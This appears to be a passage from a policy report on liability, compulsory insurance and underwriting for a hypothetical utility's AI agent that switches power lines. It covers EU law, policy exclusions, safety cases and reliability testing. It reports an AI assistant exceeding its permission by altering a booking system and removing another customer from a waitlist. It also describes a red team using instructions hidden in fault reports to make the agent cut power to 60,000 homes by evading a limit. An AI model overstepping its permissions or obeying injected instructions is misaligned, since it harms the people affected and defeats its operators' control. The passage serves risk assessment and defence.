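Operators of unlisted systems are presumed at fault, but they can rebut this by proving that they chose a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. Suppose Lindal did all of this, but a hidden fault in the language model still led the agent to reconnect a fallen line and start a fire. Lindal would owe compensation, and its insurer would pay it, only if the agent was on the list. Otherwise, the householders would have to prove a claim against a developer.

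American law offers several routes to compensation, according to Weil and colleagues. Victims can try to prove negligence or a defective product, and some unusually dangerous activities carry strict liability. Employers are also liable for harm their employees wrongfully cause at work, and courts might extend this rule to AI agents. Victims could then win by showing that a careful engineer would not have given the agent's order, even if Lindal's managers had done nothing wrong.

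The draft excuses operators when force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control, causes the damage. Lindal might blame the storm that brought the line down. A drafter could rule out this argument by stating that bad weather is no defence if the AI's response to it caused the damage.

Some European proposals would also make the defendant prove that its AI did not cause the harm. Faure and Li think this goes too far. Because AI systems are opaque, an operator might be unable to prove this and would then have to pay for accidents it did not cause. Insurers might then refuse to cover the operator.

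### Which harms, and for how long

The draft covers death, injury and property damage. It also covers "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss, which could include some wrongful decisions about people. But a restaurant that loses a night's trade in a blackout would probably get nothing, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

Small losses are also hard to claim. Under the draft, customers who have a contract with the operator get nothing for property damage of less than €500, so they would have to rely on the contract. If a blackout spoiled €40 of food in each of 500,000 homes, the total loss would be €20 million, but no household could claim under the draft. A legislator might prefer fixed payments for ordinary outages and keep compulsory insurance for injuries and serious damage.

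Injured people would have 30 years to sue. For property damage, the limit would be ten years after the damage or 30 years after the AI operation that caused it, whichever comes first. Lindal would therefore need an occurrence policy, because a claims-made policy would protect an injured child only if Lindal kept renewing it until the child sued.

### The minimum amount of cover

Under the draft, an operator owes at most €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage or immaterial harm from one operation of its system. Everyone harmed shares these amounts. The insurance only has to match them, so Lindal would need €3 million of cover for each operation.

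If the agent started a fire that destroyed €25 million of property, the owners would get 4 cents for each euro they lost, so someone who lost a €400,000 house would get €16,000. If a winter blackout killed ten people, their families would share €2 million.

The draft makes all the victims share the low ceilings, which doesn't fit the European Parliament's justification that they concerned harm to a single person from a single operation. German law allows up to €12 million for one accident caused by an automated car, four times what the draft would allow for a fire that destroyed a village.

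Victims might get more under other laws. The draft leaves in place claims based on contracts and on product liability, consumer, anti-discrimination, labour and environmental rules. It doesn't say whether victims could also claim more by proving ordinary negligence. It encourages national governments to set up temporary funds for disasters that go far beyond the ceilings, so someone other than the operator's insurer would pay for most of the damage.

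The draft does not set a yearly minimum, and it's unclear what counts as one operation. Suppose a faulty update leads Lindal's agent to reconnect 20 fallen lines in one night, and each starts a fire. The draft's ceilings add up to €60 million if each order to reconnect a line is a separate operation, but the victims share €3 million if all 20 orders are one operation. The law should define an operation. Reinsurers often treat losses from one storm within 72 hours as one event, and a drafter could use a similar rule for losses from one AI fault.

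It would be better to base the minimum on the cost of a serious accident. Suppose Lindal's worst plausible fire would cost €250 million and Lindal could pay only €60 million before going bankrupt. Other people would bear the remaining €190 million. No AI policy now on sale would pay that much, but Lindal does not have to rely on AI policies alone. Large utilities often have general liability insurance with much higher limits, and a legislator could accept it if the insurers confirmed in writing that it covers harm caused by AI.

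A reasonable starting point for Lindal would be €100 million per event and per year. Faure and Li point out that a law can limit the insurance it requires without limiting what the company owes. If a fire caused €250 million in damage, victims could count on insurance for the first €100 million and would have to compete with Lindal's other creditors for the rest.

If two fires in the same year cost €60 million each, a €100 million yearly limit would leave €20 million unpaid. The law could therefore require Lindal, once claims have used up half its cover, to restore it within 30 days or stop using the agent.

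### How a policy can satisfy the law and pay nothing

A high limit is useless if the policy excludes the main risk. Suppose the law requires €100 million of liability insurance without restricting exclusions. Lindal buys a cheap policy that excludes failures to supply electricity, faults in AI models built by other companies, and cyberattacks.

| What happens | Claims against Lindal | What the policy pays |
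|---|---|---|
| A technician enters the wrong location for a switch, and the agent's next order injures a passer-by | €2 million | €2 million |
| A fault in the language model leads the agent to reconnect a fallen line and start a fire | €27 million | Nothing |
| The agent opens the wrong switches in January, and people die in the cold | €40 million | Nothing |
| A hacker takes over the agent and damages factory equipment | €15 million | Nothing |

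Lindal has obeyed the law, but its policy pays only €2 million of the €84 million. The European Parliament warned that operators might choose the cheapest insurance rather than the best cover. Its draft requires insurance to be "adequate" for the amounts and extent of compensation, which a court might interpret as banning such exclusions. But victims would have to win that argument after the accident, when it is too late for Lindal to buy a better policy.

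Exclusions like these exist in ordinary insurance. The Insurance Services Office has an optional exclusion for utilities that removes cover for injury and damage caused by a failure to supply enough electricity, gas or water. The exclusion does not apply if the failure results from sudden accidental damage to the supply equipment. If Lindal's agent opened a working switch by mistake, no equipment would have been damaged, so the exclusion would still apply.

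Conditions can have the same effect as exclusions. An insurer might cover Lindal only if an engineer approves every switching order. With 137 orders a day, engineers might start approving them without checking, or Lindal might stop asking for approval. The insurer could then refuse to pay for a fire because Lindal had broken the condition.

A legislator can prevent most of this by listing the exclusions that are allowed and banning all others. The list could include war, nuclear accidents and the operator's own losses, but it should not include AI involvement, faults in a supplier's model or failure to supply. Insurers will object most strongly to covering model faults, because one fault could cause accidents at many utilities at once. The law could let them set a lower coverage limit for such faults, but not exclude them.

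Faure and Li also recommend copying European motor insurance, so that victims could claim directly from the insurer even if the policyholder had broken the contract. The insurer could still demand its money back from Lindal, so Lindal would have a reason to obey the conditions. The insurer should also pay victims in full up to the limit and then collect the deductible from Lindal, because a bankrupt company might never pay its share.

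### Proof of cover and other kinds of security

The Parliament's draft would require operators to have insurance, but it creates no certificate or register, and no penalty for operators that don't comply. Infrastructure regulators could make proof of cover a condition of the operator's licence. They would need to see the whole policy, because a certificate that shows only the limit would make Lindal's cheap policy look adequate. The insurer should also have to warn the regulator before cancelling the policy, so that Lindal has time to replace it or turn the agent off.

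Cover that is adequate in January may be inadequate by June if Lindal has replaced the model. Weil suggests yearly policies that cover ordinary updates but that insurers reassess after major changes. Weil's proposal is for developers, but the same approach would suit Lindal. Its insurer would have to reassess the policy if the agent were given control of a new part of the network, but not after a minor software fix.

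Lawmakers also have to decide whether operators can use their own money instead of insurance. The Parliament's draft accepted "voluntary corporate insurance funds" if they were large enough. Faure and Li, who favour a wider choice, point to the EU's rules on storing carbon dioxide underground, which let companies use bank guarantees, letters of credit or money held by a third party. Companies must show that the security will be valid before they start injecting the gas.

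Money in Lindal's ordinary bank account would be poor security, because Lindal could spend it before an accident or lose it to other creditors afterwards. A separate fund that only victims can draw on would protect them better. But neither a fund nor a bank guarantee gives an outside insurer a reason to examine the AI. One compromise is to make an independent insurer provide the first €40 million of cover and let Lindal choose how to secure the other €60 million. Most accidents would cost less than €40 million, so the insurer would pay for them and have a strong interest in preventing them.

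### When no insurer will sell the cover

The European Parliament said uncertainty should not make premiums prohibitively high, and asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies. It rejected using a publicly funded EU-level compensation scheme to fill gaps in cover. This left operators with no clear way to comply if insurers refused to cover them.

The best response depends on why insurers are refusing. If they cover other distributors but not Lindal, they may have found something wrong with its system, and Lindal should go back to manual switching until it fixes the problem. If they refuse every distributor, the regulator could avoid a ban by allowing operators to use another form of financial security for a year, with stricter supervision and a human check on the most dangerous orders. Operators should have to show written refusals from several insurers, or they could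 use the exception to avoid a high premium.

Private insurers will not cover the largest disasters. Weil suggests sharing their cost among AI developers or with the government, as the United States does in its terrorism insurance scheme. That scheme limits total payments to $100 billion a year. Governments usually help after a long national blackout anyway, and if they agree the terms beforehand, they can charge operators for the protection.

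### What happened to the European plan

The European Parliament adopted its plan in October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Only the Commission can formally propose EU laws, and it chose something weaker. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, kept the requirement to prove fault but would have made proof easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Insurance Europe objected that the disclosure rules were too vague and would encourage lawsuits. The directive would have left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

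The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers, including software developers, liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it no longer lets countries cap the total a manufacturer owes for deaths and injuries. But it does not require anyone to buy insurance. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for business. If defective software caused a fire, a homeowner could claim under the directive, but a company that lost its warehouse could not. Operators that only use the software are not normally liable under the directive.

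The AI Act's duties for high-risk infrastructure systems have also been delayed. The July amendments moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of those amendments, attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

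Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. If Lindal is a private company and its agent's design does not change significantly, the agent could stay exempt indefinitely. A national insurance law should therefore define for itself which systems it covers, rather than cover only those subject to duties under the AI Act. The Act does not require liability insurance, so it would not fill the gap even if it applied in full.

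### A requirement for Lindal

A national legislator could write Lindal's duty like this:

1. Lindal is strictly liable for injury and property damage that its AI agent causes, including through a disconnection. It may use the agent only while it has cover for this liability.
2. The cover must be at least €100 million for each event and each year. An insurer that Lindal does not control must provide the first €40 million of each. Lindal may secure the rest with insurance, a bank guarantee or a separate fund.
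3. The cover may exclude only war, nuclear accidents and Lindal's own losses. It must apply to harm that occurs while it is in force, whenever the victim claims.
4. Victims may claim directly from the insurer. It must pay them even if Lindal has broken the policy's terms, and may then recover money from Lindal or a liable developer.
5. Lindal must restore the cover within 30 days once claims have used up half of it, or stop using the agent.
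6. The regulator must receive the full policy, and 60 days' notice before it ends.

Under these terms, the insurer would pay the full €27 million for the fire listed in the table, even though the fault was in another company's model. The terms would also cover the death of a customer because Lindal had cut off the power to a ventilator. They would not cover claims from customers who believed that the ranking discriminated against them but had lost nothing.

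## Examining the operator and its safety records

Before an insurer covers Lindal's agent, its underwriter has to find out how Lindal uses the agent and what has already gone wrong. Most of this information is in Lindal's records, so the underwriter can collect it before any testing. Some underwriters may start out too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

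Two voluntary official guides help in deciding what to ask the operator. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, covers agents built on large language models.

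### What the agent can do and reach

The underwriter should ask which actions the agent can take without approval. Suppose it carries out 46,000 of its 50,000 yearly orders alone, and an engineer approves the other 4,000, which reconnect lines after a fault. The engineer can catch a mistake among the 4,000 before it does harm, but only automatic protection can stop a mistake among the rest. The underwriter also needs to know who decides which orders need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators should decide this, never the agent.

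Lindal's instructions to the agent are not enough to predict what it will do, because an agent may do anything its account allows. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

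The underwriter therefore needs a list, taken from the live system, of the equipment the agent's account can operate, because that equipment determines how large a loss can be. If Lindal has approved the agent only for rural lines serving 300,000 customers, but its account can also open switches in the city, the worst blackout could affect all 1 million customers. Accounts also tend to keep permissions they no longer need. The Australian guidance includes a fictional example in which an organization checks its purchasing agent's access only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

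CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way back in. This suits a system that only advises staff, but Lindal's agent has to send orders back. An attacker who took over the agent could also send orders, so the agent is a worse risk than an advisory system with the same error rate.

### How staff take over

CISA advises operators to make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual control, and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to do so. A written plan is little evidence that an operator could make the switch. If a storm requires 600 switching orders in a night, and Lindal's four engineers can each safely issue ten an hour, they would need 15 hours. The underwriter should ask for the staff rota and the record of the last busy shift Lindal ran without the agent.

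Approval records show whether engineers check the agent's work. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often staff override the agent. An engineer who approved all 4,000 orders may have had a very good agent, or may have stopped reading the orders. If approvals typically took three seconds, the second explanation is more likely.

### How Lindal approves and reverses changes

An agent's safety record applies to the version that produced it. Lindal may have run its agent for two years and 100,000 orders, but if the developer replaced the language model three months ago, only about 12,500 of those orders came from the current version. The underwriter should ask which version was running on each date, who approved each change and what they tested beforehand.

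Lindal also needs a way to return to the previous version. This may depend on the model company, which could have withdrawn the old model. The supply contract should require notice before any change. CISA also wants suppliers to tell operators if they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Returning to the previous version limits further harm, but it does not stop physical damage already under way, such as a fire.

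### Who answers for AI risk

Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information is about who is in charge, what powers they have, what their record is and how well they understand AI. They suggest asking whether the people in charge can explain the "rule of two", which says that an AI agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making significant changes.

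Lindal's agent might break the rule by reading fault reports that customers type into a website, seeing private network data and operating switches. Someone could then hide an instruction in a fault report and get the agent to act on it. To prevent this, Lindal could have a separate program reduce each report to a location and a fault code before the agent sees it. A manager who has never considered this problem has probably missed other safety problems.

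The underwriter should also find out who has the authority to turn the agent off at night. If only a director who is asleep at home can do it, a small fault has more time to cause serious damage and lead to a large claim.

### Incidents, near misses and past tests

Fires are too rare for an underwriter to learn much about one utility from them, but near misses are more common. Suppose engineers at Fenland Power stopped 40 dangerous orders last year, and drills suggest that they miss about one in 100. About 0.4 a year would then get through. If one in 20 of those started a fire, the chance of a fire would be about 2% a year. This estimate is rough, but the underwriter can make it from a single year's records.

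An empty log may only mean that nobody fills it in. The underwriter can compare it with the records the switches generate automatically. The Australian guidance recommends running agents where they cannot alter logs, and CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in those logs so that investigators can tell its commands from an engineer's.

Past test reports are useful if they include which version the testers examined, who paid them, what failed and what Lindal did about it. A report that lists six faults and how each was repaired is better evidence than a one-page statement that the system passed. The file should also include whatever the developer has published about the model's alignment.

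### Making the argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made offshore oil companies write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case for Lindal would use the records in the file as evidence for a safety claim that an underwriter could challenge.

Lindal would start by looking for hazards. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each order a controller can give, analysts ask how harm could result if the controller gave it wrongly, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. For example, ordering a line reconnected too early could kill a repair worker, while failing to order it could kill a patient at home.

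Suppose Lindal claims that an order likely to kill someone will reach the equipment no more than once in 1,000 years. The claim relies on an interlock, a simple device with fixed rules that blocks certain orders, such as one to reconnect a line while a crew is working on it. Lindal argues that one in 100,000 of the agent's orders is dangerous, which is one every two years, and that the interlock fails to block one in 500 of these.

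| Lindal's claim | Lindal's evidence | Where the underwriter would press |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives at most one dangerous order in 100,000 | None in 12,500 live orders and 47,500 simulated ones | Even if the simulator is perfect, the true rate could be as high as one in 20,000 |
| The interlock misses at most one dangerous order in 500 | The maker's certificate and yearly inspections | Does it read the same sensors as the agent? |
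| Engineers can take over within ten minutes | A drill on a quiet afternoon | Could they do it in a storm, and keep going all night? |
| The agent operates only rural lines | Its written instructions | Which switches can its account reach? |
| These claims remain true after an update | Lindal tests every new version | Can the model company make changes without telling Lindal? |

The question about sensors could matter most. Fenland's fire began with a misread sensor, and Lindal can multiply the two failure rates only if the agent and the interlock fail independently. If one in 20 of the agent's dangerous orders comes from a false sensor reading that also fools the interlock, a dangerous order will reach the equipment about once in 40 years instead of once in 1,000.

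In official guidance, CISA and its partners conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Lindal can reply that the interlock makes the final decision about reconnecting a line. But the interlock would not stop the agent from cutting off too many homes in January, so Lindal would need another fixed limit on how many customers the agent can disconnect at once. Even then, Lindal would go against the Australian guidance, which would restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

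A safety case can also make an unsafe system seem safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. A public inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An underwriter should therefore ask an engineer who did not help write Lindal's safety case to try to prove it wrong.

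### Which standards an insurer can lean on

If an auditor has already checked an operator against a published standard, the insurer has less to check itself. Trout and colleagues compare four standards for AI:

| Standard | What it requires | How often it changes | Does passing depend on test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 (2023) | A system for managing AI, with few technical details | Probably about every five years | No. It requires testing but sets no pass mark |
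| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Nothing, because it is voluntary; it recommends practices and some technical controls | Every few years | No. There is no certificate |
| STAR for AI (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance | Detailed technical controls, mainly for cybersecurity | Unknown | No. It requires testing but sets no pass mark |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | Detailed controls for the security, safety and reliability of agents | Every three months | Yes. The agent has to reach set scores in tests that are repeated quarterly |

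The differences matter if Lindal's agent invents a report that a line is clear. ISO 42001 does not mention such fabrications, though it requires the organisation to define how it checks its systems. The American framework recommends ways to measure and reduce fabrications, and STAR for AI has a general control for invalid outputs. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards and requires third-party tests for certification.

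AIUC-1 looks the most useful of the four to an underwriter, but the comparison comes from a paper whose lead author's company, AIUC, writes AIUC-1 and sells insurance tied to it. The paper discloses this and lists AIUC-1's disadvantages, such as the burden of keeping up with frequent changes.

AIUC presents its link to insurance as a strength, arguing in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with its co-founder Rajiv Dattani, that a tester whose work backs an insurance policy has a stake in the result. That is true only to the extent that AIUC itself loses money on claims, so another insurer should ask how much of each loss AIUC bears. AIUC also uses outside auditors such as BSI, a British certification company that checks the operational controls of companies seeking the certificate.

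None of the four was written for a power grid. AIUC-1 focuses on agents in ordinary businesses and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. CISA notes that international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing. NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework* and plans a version for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists predictable behaviour, safe failure and rigorous testing among the planned version's topics.

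Infrastructure companies follow older standards that fill part of this gap. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems and sorts them into four levels of reliability. A level 2 system that is seldom needed may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed, so an interlock that misses one dangerous order in 500 would be at level 2. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Under this standard, operators divide their networks into zones, control the links between them and match the protection to the attackers they expect.

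IEC 61508 works best when engineers can specify exactly what a system should do, which they cannot do for a large language model. An underwriter could apply IEC 61508 to Lindal's interlock, IEC 62443 to the network around the agent, and AIUC-1 or something similar to the agent itself. A certificate for one of these parts gives the underwriter little information about the other two.

### Why questionnaires fail

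If insurers sent Lindal a form instead of examining its records, they might not discover a wrong answer until after a loss. Cyber insurers relied on such forms for years. International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told its insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used it for its firewall but not its servers. Travelers sued in 2022 to cancel the policy, and the company agreed to give it up.

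Travelers could rely on a form because it could cancel the policy if an answer was wrong. The duty drafted for Lindal would require the insurer to pay victims even then, and the insurer would have to try to recover the money from Lindal, which might be bankrupt. That insurer would therefore have a much stronger reason to check the answers before issuing the policy.

Forms also go out of date. Trout and colleagues object that a yearly questionnaire captures a single moment and reduces complicated safeguards to yes-or-no answers. Lindal could truthfully answer that a human approves dangerous orders, even if that person spends three seconds on each one.

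Insurers that ask better questions may still not know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to know even less about this than cyber insurers did, and expect most to lack the technical staff to find out. An insurer that collects the same set of records from every utility could at least start to learn which items predict claims.

### What deeper access costs the operator

A proper examination takes engineers away from other work. Suppose one insurer's examination would cost Lindal €150,000 in staff time and fees, while another insurer offers the same cover at the same price and only asks for a completed form. Lindal will choose the second insurer unless the first cuts its premium by more than €150,000. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward deeper access with meaningfully lower premiums. A legislator could also require every insurer to obtain the same minimum file,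 so that none could win customers by asking for less.

Access also creates a security risk. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents are highly valuable to attackers and remain so for years. Lindal could let auditors read them on its premises without taking copies, though this would slow the audit.

Lindal may also worry that a claimant will use its records in court. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's safety design as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. A memo about an unrepaired fault could then count against Lindal. Under strict liability, victims would not need the memo to win, but a regulator or a criminal court might still use it.

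Lindal can give an auditor access to its logs and control room, but only the model company can let the auditor examine the model itself. Lindal would have to negotiate that access before buying the agent, when it still has some bargaining power.

### When to refuse cover

An underwriter should refuse to cover Lindal's agent, at least until Lindal fixes the problem, if any of these is true:

1. The agent can expand its own permissions, alter its logs or switch off the interlock.
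2. Only the language model's judgement prevents an order that could kill someone.
3. Engineers could not run the network safely without the agent during a storm.
4. The model company can change the model without telling Lindal, or Lindal has no safe way to reverse a bad update.
5. Nobody on duty has the authority to turn the agent off.
6. Lindal's incident log omits dangerous orders that appear in the equipment's own records.
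7. Lindal will not let the insurer see the evidence behind its safety case.

Lindal could fix most of these with engineering work, more staff or a better contract. The incomplete log is harder to fix, because the underwriter would have to doubt everything else in the file. If Lindal left the events out deliberately, it should not get cover just by correcting the log.

A missing ISO 42001 certificate is not a good reason to refuse cover, and neither is a long list of near misses that Lindal recorded, investigated and acted on. If an insurer punished Lindal for the list, Lindal would probably report fewer near misses the following year, whether or not the agent had become safer.

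## Testing the system and reading the results

Lindal's records cover only what has already happened to its agent. To find out how the agent would respond to a false sensor reading or an unusually bad storm, the insurer needs someone to test it. Testing it on the live network would endanger customers, so the testers connect the agent to a simulator, which calculates what each switching order would do to Lindal's lines.

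### Four kinds of test

An insurer can estimate yearly losses by multiplying how often a system fails each time it is used, how much a failure costs and how much the operator uses the system. Lindal's logs supply the last figure, 50,000 orders a year. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test that help with the other two:

| Test | What the testers do | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
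| Benchmark | Give many systems the same standard problems | How the system compares with others |
| Performance evaluation | Run the system in the conditions it will meet at work | How often it fails |
| Red teaming | Try to make the system fail | How much its worst failures could cost |
| Fault injection, or chaos testing | Break something the system depends on | Whether a small fault turns into an accident, and how far it spreads |

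Suppose an industry body publishes a benchmark of 400 switching problems with agreed answers. Lindal's agent solves 97% of them and a rival product solves 91%. These scores help the insurer decide which product to examine first, but they are little use for estimating Lindal's losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pass-or-fail score leaves out the value of whatever the agent could damage. Xu, Dai and colleagues would insure an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions, because the same model can be harmless in one job and catastrophic in another.

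**Performance evaluation.** The testers pick 3,000 situations at random from Lindal's records, each from a different incident, and let the agent respond in the simulator. They look for dangerous orders, meaning ones likely to hurt someone if they reached the equipment, and find none. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends checking the agent's steps as well as the outcome, because an agent can reach the right answer by an unsafe route. It also recommends counting a response as a success if the agent recognises that it is unsure and calls an engineer.

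Three red teams work separately, each with the access a customer or contractor would have. One team hides instructions in customers' fault reports and gets the agent to cut off 60,000 homes, in steps too small to trigger the limit on mass disconnections. The insurer now knows that a loss of this size is possible, although a better team might find a worse one.

If all three teams had found nothing, the insurer would need to know how good they were at finding weaknesses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends trying the same methods on a system with a known weakness. Suppose teams find a planted weakness in nine out of ten copies of the agent that have it, and wrongly report it in one out of ten copies without it. A single unsuccessful attempt then divides the odds that Lindal's agent has the weakness by nine. Kaur calculates that testers using a fixed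 list of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 with the same reliability.

**Fault injection.** The testers feed the agent a false sensor reading in each of 400 runs, and it gives 12 dangerous orders. Lindal's interlock, the simple device that blocks certain orders, stops nine but lets three through because it relies on the same sensor. If sensors give a false reading during one order in 1,000, the agent will receive 50 false readings a year, and about 0.4 dangerous orders a year will reach the equipment. The performance evaluation was unlikely to reveal this problem, because only about three of its 3,000 situations would have included a false reading.

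The testers should also reword the fault reports. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models. Most coped well when the researchers made their software tools fail at random, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded.

### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the agent fails at a rate of p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is approximately

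p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the runs are independent and represent real use. For Lindal's 50,000 orders a year, it gives these results:

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | Dangerous orders a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 0.1, or one in ten years |

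Lindal's agent would take 30 years to give 1.5 million orders.

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has completed ten runs without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is 25.9%, but someone who began with no idea of the rate would estimate a one in 12 chance of failure on the next run.

A test without failures is good evidence that failures are not common, but it can easily miss rare ones. Kaur calculates that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, while a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance. An agent that gave one dangerous order in 10,000 would pass Lindal's 3,000-run test about three times out of four, and would then give five dangerous orders a year.

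Each failure increases the number of runs testers need. To show with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time, they need 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three, according to *CORE-RL* (2026). A single failure in Lindal's 3,000 runs would raise the 95% upper bound on dangerous orders from 50 a year to about 79.

If Lindal repairs the fault and asks the testers to ignore that failure, they should still start the count again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system.

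### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once would expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure.

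As testers find and fix bugs, each fix tends to improve reliability less, because the bugs that cause the most failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a military control system whose testers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

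They also show how little an observer can conclude from a clean record alone. If a system has run for time T without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T / (T + t). Two years without a serious failure would therefore give Lindal an even chance of two more, and only a 17% chance of another ten.

A switching agent is easier to test than a flight computer, which processes ten or more inputs a second. Lindal's agent gives about six orders an hour. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate very high reliability in a slow system if they can run it much faster than real time. If the simulator needed 30 seconds for each order, 100 machines could finish 1.5 million runs in just over five days. But three years of Lindal's records contain only 150,000 orders, so the testers would have to invent most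 of the test situations.

They would also have to trust the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and concluded that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and about how testers judge the results had become more important. Suppose Lindal's simulator ignores the current that rooftop solar panels can feed into a disconnected line, and that current matters for one order in 1,000. Even 1.5 million clean runs would then give no information about how the agent handles those 50 orders a year.

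Other engineers had cited the two researchers as saying that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In 2011 the researchers denied having set any such limit and said that the rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, also recommends statistical testing, while acknowledging that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

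### What can make up for missing tests

An insurer can also consider the developer's past work. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n of a developer's earlier products met their reliability targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the next product has a (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of meeting its target. After five successes, that is 86%. Even this is optimistic if the earlier products were conventional software and the new one uses a large language model.

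Expert opinion can help too. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to remain part of the case for a system's safety, because claims about reliability are rarely certain. But the insurer must also consider what happens if the expert is wrong. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that Lindal's agent gives only one dangerous order in ten years, but thinks it would give 50 a year if that estimate is wrong. The expected rate is then about 0.6 dangerous orders a year, mostly because of the 1% chance that the engineer is wrong.

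A protective device can reduce the risk much more than extra test runs can. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 50 dangerous orders a year. If the interlock misses one in 500 of them, at most one every ten years would reach the equipment. Supporting that rate without an interlock would take 1.5 million clean runs. However, this calculation assumes that the AI system and the interlock fail independently, and the fault-injection test showed that they do not. Lindal would gain more by giving the interlock its own sensor than by paying for another 27,000 runs.

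A second AI agent would be a weaker safeguard. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood develop a way to assess two different systems running in parallel without measuring how often they fail together. Their method builds on earlier work in which one of the systems may be simple enough to contain no design faults. An interlock with a few fixed rules might be that simple, but even a perfectly designed one can let a dangerous order through if its sensor gives a wrong reading.

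Lindal can also introduce the agent in stages. It might start with rural lines that account for a tenth of its orders, where mistakes would affect fewer people. The agent would take about seven months to give 3,000 orders there, and the insurer would still need evidence about the city.

Lindal would probably have engineers approve every order during this stage. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that a clean record under human review does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate after the reviewers leave. Lindal should therefore record each order before the engineer sees it, and count any dangerous order as a failure even if the engineer stops it.

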